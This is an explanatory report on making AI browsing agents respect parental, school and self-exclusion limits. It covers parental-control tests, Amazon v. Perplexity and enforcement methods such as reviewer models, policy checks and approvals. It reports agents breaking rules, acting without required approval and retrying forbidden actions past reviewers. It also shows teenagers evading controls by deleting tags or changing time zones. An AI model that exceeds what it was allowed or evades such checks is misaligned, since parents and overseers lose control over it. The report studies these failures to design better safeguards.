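Google gives Chrome administrators much more precise control than a parent's on-off switch. GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs lists the sites where auto browse may act, and GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs lists those where it may not. A separate policy controls auto browse in general. Administrators can apply different Chrome settings to different groups of accounts, so a company could let its purchasing team's agents use suppliers' sites while blocking other employees' agents from them. Changes usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

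A family could use the same system with one group for each child. Maya's group would block betting and alcohol sites, and her younger brother's would allow only a dozen sites their parents chose. The blocklist would need regular updates because new betting sites appear all the time, but filter companies already sell lists of sites by category. An approved list is easier to maintain and safer for a young child, but it would make the agent much less useful for research.

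No equivalent appears to exist for families. Family Link's site lists can't serve this purpose because Google doesn't let supervised children use auto browse. Google has little reason to build a family version while it bars minors from the agent. OpenAI has more reason to build one because it lets teenagers as young as 13 use an agent, but it gives parents no list of sites.

OpenAI says that other safety protections still apply when a parent leaves a feature on, and that it now publishes tests of how its models handle under-18s, including on age-restricted goods and services. But it describes these tests as covering sensitive content, so they may not show whether the agent would open a betting site or put wine in a basket. Always refusing to sell alcohol to minors also wouldn't enforce a rule that only Maya's parents had made.

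### Do the limits work in practice?

Lyonne Zhu, of the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), ran an early test of OpenAI's parental controls using a simulated teenager's account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* dates the test to November 2025, nine months before the teen version of ChatGPT. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* identifies problems with age assurance, slow enforcement, risky content and purchases made within a chat. Tests with a simulated account can show that these problems exist but not how many teenagers encounter them.

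The purchases in Zhu's test are the part most relevant to agents because they have effects outside the conversation. Common Sense Media later saw ChatGPT show accounts registered as 13-year-olds product recommendations with photos, prices and links to buy. Showing a link still falls short of an agent completing the order. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* tested only conversations.

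Common Sense Media's October assessment is the largest of these tests. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August 2026 and the rest between 25 August and 28 September, after OpenAI launched the teen version. Most of the accounts claimed to belong to users aged 13 to 17, and some were linked to a parent. The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen version may not account for every difference in the results.

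The most useful results for agents concern limits parents set. "Study hours" is meant to start new chats in a tutoring mode at times the parent chooses. It did this by putting "@study" at the start of the teenager's message, and the teenager could delete that tag. With the tag deleted, ChatGPT completed every homework assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI accurately describes the feature as a default, but a parent who sets a schedule may well think of it as a rule. An agent provider would have the same problem if it added "do not visit gambling sites" to a child's request as text the child could delete.

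Quiet hours were much harder to avoid. During the scheduled time, the app shut down and the teenager couldn't open a chat. But the testers could get back in by changing the device's time zone, and a teenager could do the same to use the agent at midnight. OpenAI could fix this by using the parent's time zone, as Common Sense Media recommends.

OpenAI's objection mainly concerns the alerts. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents and had conversations that explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted between a few minutes and an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI said most of the tests might have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI told the testers that accounts must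 be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive.

Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't say how many of each, so it is hard to know how much of that experiment is still valid. The objection can't explain the results from an account that the group had used for several weeks before the launch. That account produced only two alerts from 990 prompts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, both alerts came faster, within an hour of testing on those topics. The three-hour delay also doesn't affect the homework or time-zone results, which the testers observed directly.

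Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it assesses. It says it has full editorial independence, and a rating this harsh doesn't suggest it was trying to please a funder. The group also campaigns for stronger protections, which could make its judgements harsher. The individual findings are more useful than the overall rating because other researchers can repeat them.

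### Should minors have agents at all?

A ban is easier to enforce than a set of limits, since the provider only has to recognise the user and refuse. It is also easier to explain to parents. But it works only on accounts the provider recognises as a teenager's, and it gives teenagers a reason to hide their age. A teenager who wants auto browse has to claim to be an adult or borrow an adult's account, and either way she loses the protections designed for her age.

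OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* argues that teenagers should have access to AI with safeguards. Common Sense Media agrees that minors should have their own versions of AI products, but wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* adds that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or use them. If so, the default settings matter more than the number of controls parents can adjust.

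The choice between banning teenagers and offering them a limited agent depends on how many a ban would push onto adult accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teenagers want an agent. Under a ban, 30 would use an adult account and 70 would go without. With a limited agent available, 10 would use an adult account and 90 would use the limited one. The limited agent would then reduce the total risk only if it were less than about 22% as risky as an adult's agent, because 90 teenagers would use it but only 20 fewer would use adult accounts. Nobody seems to have measured the real numbers. The calculation also ignores the benefits of an agent, such as finding sources for homework or helping a disabled teenager fill in forms.

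OpenAI's current agent for teenagers would struggle to meet that standard for a family like Maya's. It is on by default, it can visit public websites from outside the home filter, and her parents can't choose which ones. Google's ban is the safer default until providers offer something better. A better agent would stay off until a parent turned it on, open only approved sites at first, and ask the parent to confirm purchases. Maya could then use it to search the library catalogue or compare train times, and would have less reason to borrow her father's account.

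## Whose rules should an agent follow, and who answers when it breaks them?

The simplest proposal is that an agent should have exactly the same access as its user. If Maya, who is 14, may read a website, her agent may read it for her; otherwise it may not. Several papers from 2026 defend versions of this principle, mainly to stop websites from shutting agents out. The principle is harder to apply when people disagree about what the user may do, as when a parent forbids something the law allows or an adult wants to drop a limit he set on himself.

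This section relies mostly on legal and philosophical arguments. One study interviewed parents, but about chatbots rather than agents. No court appears to have ruled on an agent that broke a restriction on its user.

### The case for equal access

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's access rights and obligations. For example, an agent could open a newspaper's paywalled articles only if the person it represented was a subscriber. Websites would limit how quickly agents could request pages rather than block the agents. In return, agents would identify themselves in each request and state whom they represented and what they intended to do.

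Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. The surrogate exercises the patient's authority, not her own, so a hospital that ignores her is ignoring the patient. They also compare the agent to a browser, since a website that lets someone in shouldn't treat her differently for using Safari instead of Chrome.

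Websites can forbid customers to lend an account to a friend, so perhaps they should be able to forbid agents too. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid, whereas an AI agent was never going to be a customer. That reply is good when the agent works only for its user, but weaker when the agent's provider also benefits. The provider may benefit when it keeps a page fetched for one person and uses it to answer another. Chen, Canini and colleagues observed the ChatGPT and Claude apps reusing pages in this way.

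Pattison and colleagues would let a website restrict agents if the restriction reduced a concrete risk, no milder restriction would work, and its benefits outweighed its harms. Safety, fraud, server costs and other people's privacy would count as reasons, but protecting a company's market position would not. Under this test, a supermarket could probably stop agents from buying wine until it had confirmed the customer's age, but it could not stop them from buying bread. Websites would have to disclose their rules, and agents would have to identify themselves. Where people can browse anonymously, an agent could show that somebody had authorised it without revealing who.

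Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, make an economic argument for a more conditional right. An account holder could authorise software to use her own privileges, but no others, and could withdraw that authority at any time. Without a right like this, they argue, companies will invest too little in agents. Suppose a provider must spend £1 million to make its agent work well on a shopping site, and will then earn £1.5 million from it. Once the provider has spent the money, the site can threaten to block the agent unless it receives half the revenue. The provider would then lose £250,000, so it will not build the agent if it expects the threat.

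An unconditional right would create a different problem, because agent providers have little reason to prevent harm to websites or other people. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. A website could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could refuse an uncertified one. Certified agents would have to meet standards such as explicit user authorisation and auditable records. Zhang and Xu's simulations support this arrangement, but they use values chosen for illustration, so the results show how the argument works without estimating the size of the gains.

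Their model includes a user, an agent provider and a website, but no parent or other rule-setter. Certification could also require agents to respect restrictions on their users, which would help Maya's family more than a right to delegate alone.

### Equal permission, unequal effect

It is unclear what "the user's access" means for a restricted user. Suppose Maya wants a £35 pair of headphones. She can legally buy them and the shop will sell them to her, but her parents cap her spending at £30 a week. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent should be bound by the same limits as its user, which plausibly include the cap. But the shop doesn't know about the cap, so an agent bound only by the website's rules would buy the headphones.

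A child's medical surrogate is usually a parent, whom the child did not choose. The comparison with a surrogate therefore supports an agent that answers to Maya's parents at least as well as it supports one that answers to Maya.

Even an agent with exactly Maya's permissions could achieve things she could not. Suppose her home filter misses 2% of betting sites. If she tries three sites by hand, she has about a 6% chance of reaching at least one. An agent that tries 100 sites has about an 87% chance, assuming the filter is equally likely to miss each.

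Bandara and colleagues point out that websites were built on the assumption that each visitor is one person who acts at human speed and is accountable for what she does. They propose limiting the rate of requests. Rate limits protect a website's servers but would do little to restrain Maya's agent, which could try 100 different sites once each.

Pattison and colleagues discuss an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which began editing and creating Wikipedia pages in March 2026. Wikipedia banned it after volunteers noticed. Hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers, so Pattison and colleagues would let a website restrict agents when they cause clear harm. That works when the website can observe the harm, but a betting site usually can't tell that an agent is fetching odds for a 14-year-old.

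An agent's persistence matters as well as its speed. Gamstop's 24-hour cooling-off period is useful because Daniel has to want to gamble on two different days before he can end his exclusion. If an agent could handle the removal request, he might ask only once. The agent would apply on the first possible day, then return 24 hours later to complete the removal.

An agent should therefore never do something for its user that the user may not do, and sometimes it should do less than the user could. For example, it could stop after the first blocked betting site or ask Daniel again after the 24 hours. These extra limits should apply only to restricted activities, because persistence is often useful elsewhere.

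### A teenager's health question

Suppose Maya's parents block everything about sex, and she asks her agent to find out how emergency contraception works and book a clinic appointment. Her parents have a serious claim to set the rule. They are responsible for her, they know her better than any company does, and they may worry that she will find pornography or bad advice.

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They showed the parents 12 simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and asked what concerned them and what they would change. In one, a child asks about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better. The parents wanted the chatbot to explain why it had refused, to find out what the child meant if the question was unclear, and sometimes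 to refer the child to a person. They also wanted controls that suited the child's age.

Most of the parents wanted an alert, such as a text message, when their child asked about a sensitive subject. In Maya's case, the alert would reveal what she wanted to keep private. The study is good evidence of what these parents want, but it included no children, and 24 interviews are too few to show how common their views are. The parents were also judging single exchanges with a chatbot, and they might want different rules for an agent that can book an appointment.

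The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is an attempt to reconcile these claims. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding their children "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Parents should therefore have less control as a child becomes more able to decide for herself. Other articles protect a child's privacy and her access to information, including information about health. The convention binds governments, not parents or agent providers, and the United States has never ratified it. It also doesn't specify what a child should be able to decide at each age.

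English law is more specific about medical care. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, the House of Lords held that a doctor could give contraceptive advice and treatment to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent, if she understood it well enough and the doctor judged that certain other conditions concerning her interests were met. An agent can't assess Maya's understanding as a doctor would, but it doesn't need to do so to show her a health service's page on contraception and book the appointment. The clinic can decide what treatment is suitable.

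The agent should do both without alerting her parents. But an agent leaves more traces than a chatbot, including browsing history and confirmation emails. If it promised Maya privacy and then sent the confirmation to the family's shared address, she would be worse off than if it had refused. It should warn her about any record it cannot keep private.

An exception for health information also has to be narrow. A parent whose child is recovering from anorexia may have blocked calorie counters on a doctor's advice, and an agent shouldn't unblock them just because they are about health. The exception could cover information from recognised health services and leave other sites under the parents' control. Parents should learn about the exception when they set up the account, so they don't think they have blocked something they haven't.

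### A school's rule at home

Schools have authority over their own accounts and equipment, and over pupils' schoolwork, but much less over the rest of a pupil's life. If Maya's school blocks games on its laptops, the block can reasonably continue when she takes a laptop home. It shouldn't apply to the family's own computer merely because she is a pupil. A ban on using AI for coursework concerns the work itself, so it applies wherever she does it.

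One agent task can involve several accounts with different rules. Suppose Maya asks her agent to check her school timetable and buy a train ticket home for Friday afternoon. Her school bans shopping through its accounts, and her parents cap spending from her own account. The agent should follow the school's rule while it reads the timetable and her parents' cap when it buys the ticket from her own account. If it applied every rule to the whole task, the school's ban would prevent it from buying the ticket.

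Parents usually cannot relax the school's rules on a school laptop, nor can the school relax the parents' rules on the family computer. Health information is again the hardest case, as when the Rockwood district blocked The Trevor Project. If the school's laptop is a pupil's only computer, the school has more reason to leave such sites open, even though it owns the machine.

### Daniel changes his mind

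Daniel is an adult, so nobody else has authority to stop him from gambling legally. If he asks his agent to find a casino that will accept him, a refusal can look paternalistic. But he also chose the restriction, and it is the only choice he made with this moment in mind. An agent that always follows the latest instruction would override it.

The agent should enforce the exclusion for the period he chose, and let him end it on the terms he accepted when he signed up. He agreed not to try to get round the scheme, so the agent shouldn't change a detail in his address to avoid a match, or look for foreign casinos that the scheme doesn't cover.

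An adult shouldn't be bound by every limit he has mentioned, though. If Daniel once told his agent not to let him buy biscuits, he can change his mind in the shop. He never asked for that rule to hold if he changed his mind, whereas self-exclusion is meant to hold for a minimum period even if he does. An agent provider that offered its own gambling block could ask users how long it should last and how they could end it.

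The agent also shouldn't extend the exclusion further than Daniel intended. Gamstop blocks him from using gambling accounts but doesn't forbid him to read about football or book a hotel with a casino downstairs. He might want his agent to avoid those too, but that should be his decision.

### An order of precedence

These cases suggest an order in which an agent could apply conflicting rules. Rules with the same number all apply, so the agent would follow the strictest. How software could be made to follow this order is a separate problem.

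| Order | Rule | Who can relax it | What is contestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The law | Nobody in the household | Countries differ, and a law may itself conflict with children's rights |
| 2 | Access to emergency help and basic health information | Nobody in the household | The age at which it should be private, and which sites count |
| 3 | A parent's rule for a child | The parent, with less control as the child grows up | How quickly control should shrink, and what happens when parents disagree |
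| 3 | A school's or employer's rule for its own accounts, equipment and work | The school or employer | Whether it should apply to a pupil's only computer |
| 3 | An adult's limit on himself, for the period he chose | The adult, by the exit he accepted | Whether a past choice should outweigh a present one |
| 4 | The user's current request | The user | Whether the agent has understood it |

The second line is the most contestable. Some parents will object that a company has no business overruling them about what a 12-year-old reads, and an agent provider is a poor substitute for a doctor or a court. The exception should therefore be small, but it is worth having because blocking a page about contraception may harm a child much more than allowing it would harm the parent.

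Applying the strictest rule also has a drawback. If Maya's parents are separated and one of them bans all social media, the other can never allow it, even in his own home. A family might prefer each parent's rules to apply while Maya stays with that parent. The strictest rule is a reasonable default for alcohol or gambling, where a mistake can do lasting harm, but a poor one for an ordinary disagreement about bedtime.

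### Who answers for a bottle of wine?

Suppose Maya asks her agent to order the ingredients for a risotto, and it adds a £9 bottle of white wine. The supermarket isn't on her parents' blocklist, and the order is within her spending cap.

The supermarket has the clearest legal duty. In England and Wales, the Licensing Act 2003 makes it an offence to sell alcohol to anyone under 18. A seller that believed the buyer was an adult has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to establish her age, or if nobody could reasonably have suspected from her appearance that she was under 18. An online shop dealing with an agent can't see the buyer, so it would have to rely on its checks. A driver who asks for ID at the door would catch an underage order whether Maya or her agent had placed it.

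The agent can't be liable, because it is not a legal person. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, explains that American agency law, the law on acting for somebody else, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Authority to act for another person covers the task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. If an adult asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a risotto, wine might be incidental to that task. It is much harder to argue that a 14-year-old who made the same request had authorised her agent to buy wine.

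American law on electronic transactions suggests that an agent's purchase can bind its user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by 49 states, which lets software form a contract even if no human reviews the purchase. A person may be able to cancel the purchase if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct an error. The act's wording covers errors that a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it is less clear what happens when her own agent picks the wrong item.

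Agent providers therefore have a good legal reason to show a confirmation screen, even though the screen doesn't help Maya's parents if Maya herself confirms.

Maya could also escape the contract because of her age. English and American law generally allow minors to do this, although they may have to pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food and clothing. Using an agent shouldn't change this, because Maya cannot gain legal capacity by asking software to act for her. If she used her father's account, the supermarket would have more reason to think it was dealing with an adult. Her father's liability would probably depend on whether he had let her use the account or had led the supermarket to believe she was allowed to.

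Providers can try to pass responsibility to users through their terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user might be unenforceable if a court found it grossly unfair. A provider also cannot use its terms to remove the right to cancel an uncorrectable error. The disclaimer would be especially weak against Maya, because the terms are a contract with a minor. It might be stronger against her father if he had agreed not to let others use his account.

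Whoever could have prevented the mistake should bear most of the responsibility. If Maya's parents had told the provider to block alcohol and the agent bought wine anyway, the provider should answer for breaking the rule. If her father had knowingly lent her his account, he should take more of the blame. In either case, the supermarket would still have had to check the buyer's age. These are proposals, and courts may divide responsibility differently.

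Records would help to settle such disputes. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that providers log what an agent did, when and why. A signed mandate could add proof of what the user had authorised. In Maya's case, the log would also need to record which restrictions were in force and who had set them.

### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

The best-known court case about browser agents concerns whether a shop can keep them out. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. When someone asks its assistant to find a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit this. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if Comet had identified it, but Comet didn't.

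In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, overturned that order on 4 August.

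In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for the court, held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The assistant couldn't have gained access either, because the law punishes "whoever" does so, and the assistant is a tool, not a person. The court therefore reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

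Amazon relied on a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, which had kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. He added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts should resolve ambiguities against liability. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

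The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents and had not decided whether Perplexity could be held liable under other laws, such as tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. Different evidence might also show that Perplexity controlled the assistant enough to count as accessing Amazon. Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

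Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group, supported the request, arguing that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

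Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That could matter because Smith based the ruling on the evidence then before the court.

### What the ruling leaves open for restricted users

The opinion concerns whether a website can use hacking law to keep an agent out, not whether a provider must stop an agent from letting a restricted user in. It doesn't discuss children or anyone else whose access is restricted.

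Its reasoning also may not extend to remote browsers, because the provider's own servers contact the website. Wu argues that the result shouldn't depend on where the software runs. He would presume that a provider inherits its user's authorisation as long as the agent is carrying out the user's task, but would drop that presumption if the provider used the visit for its own purposes.

Wu's test is sensible for a dispute between a website and an agent provider, but it doesn't protect restricted users. If Daniel asks his agent to find a casino, it is following his instructions when it finds one. Gamstop should still stop him from using an account at a British casino, so his agent would have no permission to inherit from him there. Maya's parents have no similar block at the supermarket, which would sell her the headphones that break her spending cap.

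The ruling also doesn't settle who "the user" is when Maya borrows her father's account. Amazon gave the account to him, but she is instructing the agent. If a court treated Maya as the person who accessed the site, it would still have to decide whether her father's permission covered her, and whether he could give that permission for something the law forbids her to buy.

Maya's parents might also sue the provider for negligence if its agent ignored a restriction they had set. They would have to show that the provider owed them or Maya a duty of care and that its failure caused harm. The August ruling addressed neither issue.

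## How can an agent be made to keep a user's restrictions?

An agent provider has four main ways to enforce a restriction. It can write the rule into the model's instructions, have a second model review what the agent does, run a policy check on each action, or ask a person. A *policy check* tests whether a proposed action is allowed and runs outside the model that plans the task. Providers can combine these methods.

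| Method | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instructions | The model reads the rule along with the task | Almost nothing | The model breaks the rule anyway |
| Reviewing model | Another model compares each action with the rule | An extra model call per action | It misses violations, especially ones that build up over several steps |
| Fixed policy check | Ordinary code allows, refuses or holds each action | Somebody must write exact rules | It can't apply a vague rule, or use facts it doesn't receive |
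| Asking a person | The agent pauses until someone approves | Interruptions and delay | The approver clicks yes out of habit, or is the wrong person |

Most of the evidence comes from agents working with business software, such as ticketing systems and customer databases. Few tests include a rule about the user, and none appears to include a parent's rule for a child. The differences between methods probably hold for families too, but the exact rates may not.

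### Rules in the model's instructions

A provider could apply the family's rules to 14-year-old Maya by adding "this user's parents do not allow gambling or alcohol sites" to the text the model reads before each step. This takes minutes to set up and works on any website. But the model has to notice when the rule applies and put it ahead of the task it is trying to finish.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that received their rules this way. The benchmark ranks the organisation's rules first, the user's preferences second and the task instructions third. If a company requires private code repositories and a user asks for a public one, the agent should make it private. In Maya's family, her parents' rules would take the place of the organisation's.

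The benchmark also introduced a measure called completion under policy, which counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any rule. Three agents completed an average of 24.3% of 375 tasks, but 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. The two groups contained different tasks, so the number of rules may not explain the whole difference, although ordinary completion hardly differed between the groups.

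These agents used GPT-4o, now an old model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. The agents worked in imitations of two business ticketing systems. A run failed if protected data reached the model, the agent's answer contained a protected value, or the agent completed a forbidden change.

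Adding six rules to the agents' instructions reduced the share of runs that failed from 63.3% to 57.6%. The rules mainly changed the agents' final answers. The share of answers containing a protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, down from 55.1%. Forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%.

Some rules also require an agent to connect facts from different places. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-using agents with 150 rules, a few of which concern age. In one of these, a rider's profile gives his age as 13, and the booking is for a solo jet-ski with a minimum driver age of 16. According to the paper's subtitle, agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". The rider may not be the person instructing the agent, but an agent that buys wine for Maya would be making much the same mistake.

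### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model receives the rule and the agent's proposed action, and decides whether to allow the action. It can interpret rules written in ordinary language, and it has no task of its own to finish.

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) built PolicyGuardBench, a dataset of about 60,000 examples, each of which pairs a rule with a record of an agent's steps. They trained a small model to detect whether the steps broke the rule. It was right 90.1% of the time and took about 23 milliseconds per example.

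Missed violations made up 90.3% of the model's errors. If violations were as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark (42.4%), the model missed about 19% of violations and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the records that followed the rule. That balance might suit a parent who dislikes interruptions, but it is poor for a rule against gambling. The model also made more errors on longer tasks. Wen and colleagues describe a shopping trip in which the agent buys alcohol despite a ban, picks up a second cake when the limit is one, and exceeds a $200 budget. A reviewer can spot the alcohol from a single step, but it has to follow the whole trip to catch the extra cake and the overspending.

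A provider's existing safety filter is unlikely to enforce a user's restrictions reliably. Wen and colleagues tested four versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of models for detecting harmful content, and found accuracy between 42% and 58%. The models tended to label nearly everything safe or nearly everything unsafe. A bottle of wine in a shopping basket isn't the kind of harmful content they learned to detect, even if the user has ruled out alcohol.

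The researchers' own model checked a working agent's actions, stopped 72% of the proposed violations and made the agent try again. The share of tasks completed within policy rose from 10.20% to 16.33%. Those percentages match five and eight successes out of 49 tasks, so the improvement may amount to three tasks.

Retrying can also let an agent get a forbidden action past a reviewer that makes mistakes. If an agent proposed three forbidden actions in a row, and the reviewer had an independent 72% chance of stopping each, at least one would get through about 63% of the time. Similar proposals will probably get similar verdicts, which would lower that figure, but a provider should still limit the number of retries.

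The reviewer has to act before the agent does. Millstone and colleagues tested a reviewer that read only the agent's messages, after the agent had used its tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of runs failed, compared with 61.9% without the reviewer. That result is little evidence about reviewers that examine actions in advance.

It also helps to control what the reviewer reads. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a shopping agent told to buy without bothering the user. A cheaper model sees the shopper's main concern and the product information, but not those instructions. Unless the product clearly meets the concern, the agent can only ask for confirmation. A reviewer for Maya's agent could work the same way, so a message like "Mum said it's fine" would have no effect on it.

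### A fixed check on each action

Maya's £30 weekly spending cap is easy to write as a policy check:

```
when Maya's agent tries to place an order:
    spent   = total she has paid since Monday
    pending = total of approved orders not yet paid
    if spent + pending + this order > £30:
        hold the order and ask a parent
    otherwise:
        allow it
```

Because the total covers every shop, the check would hold the last of three £12 orders from different shops. Including pending orders prevents two tasks from each spending £20 at the same time. The check should take the price from the checkout or the payment request, since the model might leave out delivery. It also needs a record of what Maya has bought herself, which may require a connection to her bank.

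*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that intercepts each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, collects the relevant facts and evaluates rules written in the logic language Datalog. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. The typical check took less than a millisecond.

When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. The success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on simulated airline customer-service tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Success on these tasks partly depends on following the company's rules, so blocking an agent's mistakes can help it succeed. A different set of rules, meant to protect agents from malicious instructions, cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% but also reduced success on ordinary tasks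 from 83.7% to 62.5%. The code was fast in both cases, and the main drawback was that some rules blocked useful work.

Millstone and colleagues found the largest benefit. With a fixed check, failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2% and the agents made no forbidden changes. The share of tasks fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but this overstates the loss, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the check was supposed to refuse or hold. On the five tasks that needed no intervention, the agents fulfilled the request 90% of the time, though five tasks are too few to tell how often such a check interferes with tasks like these. The researchers work for Redpanda, which uses a version of the system.

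Their design has two levels of rules. The data owner sets an upper limit on what any agent may do, and further rules can only narrow it. In a family, the parents could set the upper limit and Maya could add more restrictions, but nothing she typed would raise her parents' limit. The provider would have to attach the rules to her account, because she could delete them from her messages, as she could with ChatGPT's study-hours tag.

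A fixed check works only on actions that pass through it. If it covers the agent's browser but not its search tool, the agent can fetch forbidden material through search. The check also doesn't control what the model writes. In four of 1,065 runs with Millstone and colleagues' check, an agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the organisation's usual format. A model could also describe a violent film from memory.

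### A rule that resists code

Suppose Maya's parents add one more rule: nothing too violent. No part of a web page states how violent it is, and the parents may not have a consistent standard themselves. They might allow photographs from the Battle of the Somme for a history essay but forbid a much less bloody video of a fight outside a school. A programmer could write:

```
if violence_score(page) > 60:
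    block the page
```

The code would apply the limit of 60 exactly, but a model would have to produce the score. FORGE allows rules to use such a classifier. The result is still a reviewing model's judgement, with the same trade-off between overblocking and underblocking as any other filter. Film age ratings would be more predictable, but most web pages don't have them.

Palumbo and colleagues also use a language model to translate ordinary instructions into code, and warn that it may drop a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that every requirement has a matching rule and every rule a matching requirement. This check works for "no more than £30 a week", but it can't establish what Maya's parents mean by "too violent", because the instruction doesn't define it. Her parents could instead sort a dozen borderline examples into allowed and forbidden, and the provider could give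 those to a reviewing model. The provider should also tell them that this rule will be less reliable than the spending cap.

### Who should approve an exception?

A confirmation message doesn't enforce a restriction if it goes to the restricted user, since Maya could approve the £35 headphones herself. It has to go to the person who set the rule, in this case one of her parents.

Existing systems rarely make this distinction. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Most of the proposals try to protect the user from an agent that makes mistakes or follows malicious instructions. Only one, *GuardAgent* (2024), addresses misuse by the user. Its guard model checks a web agent's actions against rules about the user's profile, such as a ban on hotel bookings by anyone under 18. ST-WebAgentBench tests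 whether an agent asks for permission, but its simulated user approves every request, so it can't show whether the agent asked the right person.

The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to let a model decide with little explanation. When Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking, and once created an email draft because it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's old agent mode. They ran these tests as ordinary adult users in May and June 2026.

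Millstone and colleagues set out how an approval should work. The system holds the action and sends the question through a channel that the agent can't read or forge, and only an authorised person can answer. The approval covers that exact request, and if nobody answers in time, the system refuses it. For the headphones, Maya's mother would get a message on her own phone showing the shop, item and price. If the price then rose to £55, the agent would have to ask again. The researchers tested whether their prototype held requests, but not whether it could safely resume them after an approval.

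The browser could also keep payment details from the agent until someone approves. *AC4A* (2026) describes software that covers parts of a page before the agent can read them. In its flight-booking example, the agent can't retrieve the user's card details until the user grants access. In a version for children, the parent would need to grant access.

People who get too many requests start approving them without much thought, according to earlier research cited by Michael and Roesner. Millstone and colleagues suggest reviewing the rules when the number of requests grows. Maya's parents should therefore be asked about an order that exceeds her cap, but not about every web page. Frequent questions would also reveal much of what she reads. If her parents keep approving orders from the same bookshop, the provider could offer to exempt that shop.

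Daniel set his own gambling exclusion, so his agent has no other person in charge of the rule to ask. It should refuse to place a bet while the exclusion lasts. He might still want to choose a friend in advance to settle unclear cases, such as whether the agent may open a football site full of betting adverts.

### What should an agent do when it meets a block?

Small error rates matter more when an agent opens many pages. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of permitted pages and its errors are independent. An agent that needs 40 permitted pages will be wrongly blocked at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. For a person who reads ten pages, the probability is about 18%.

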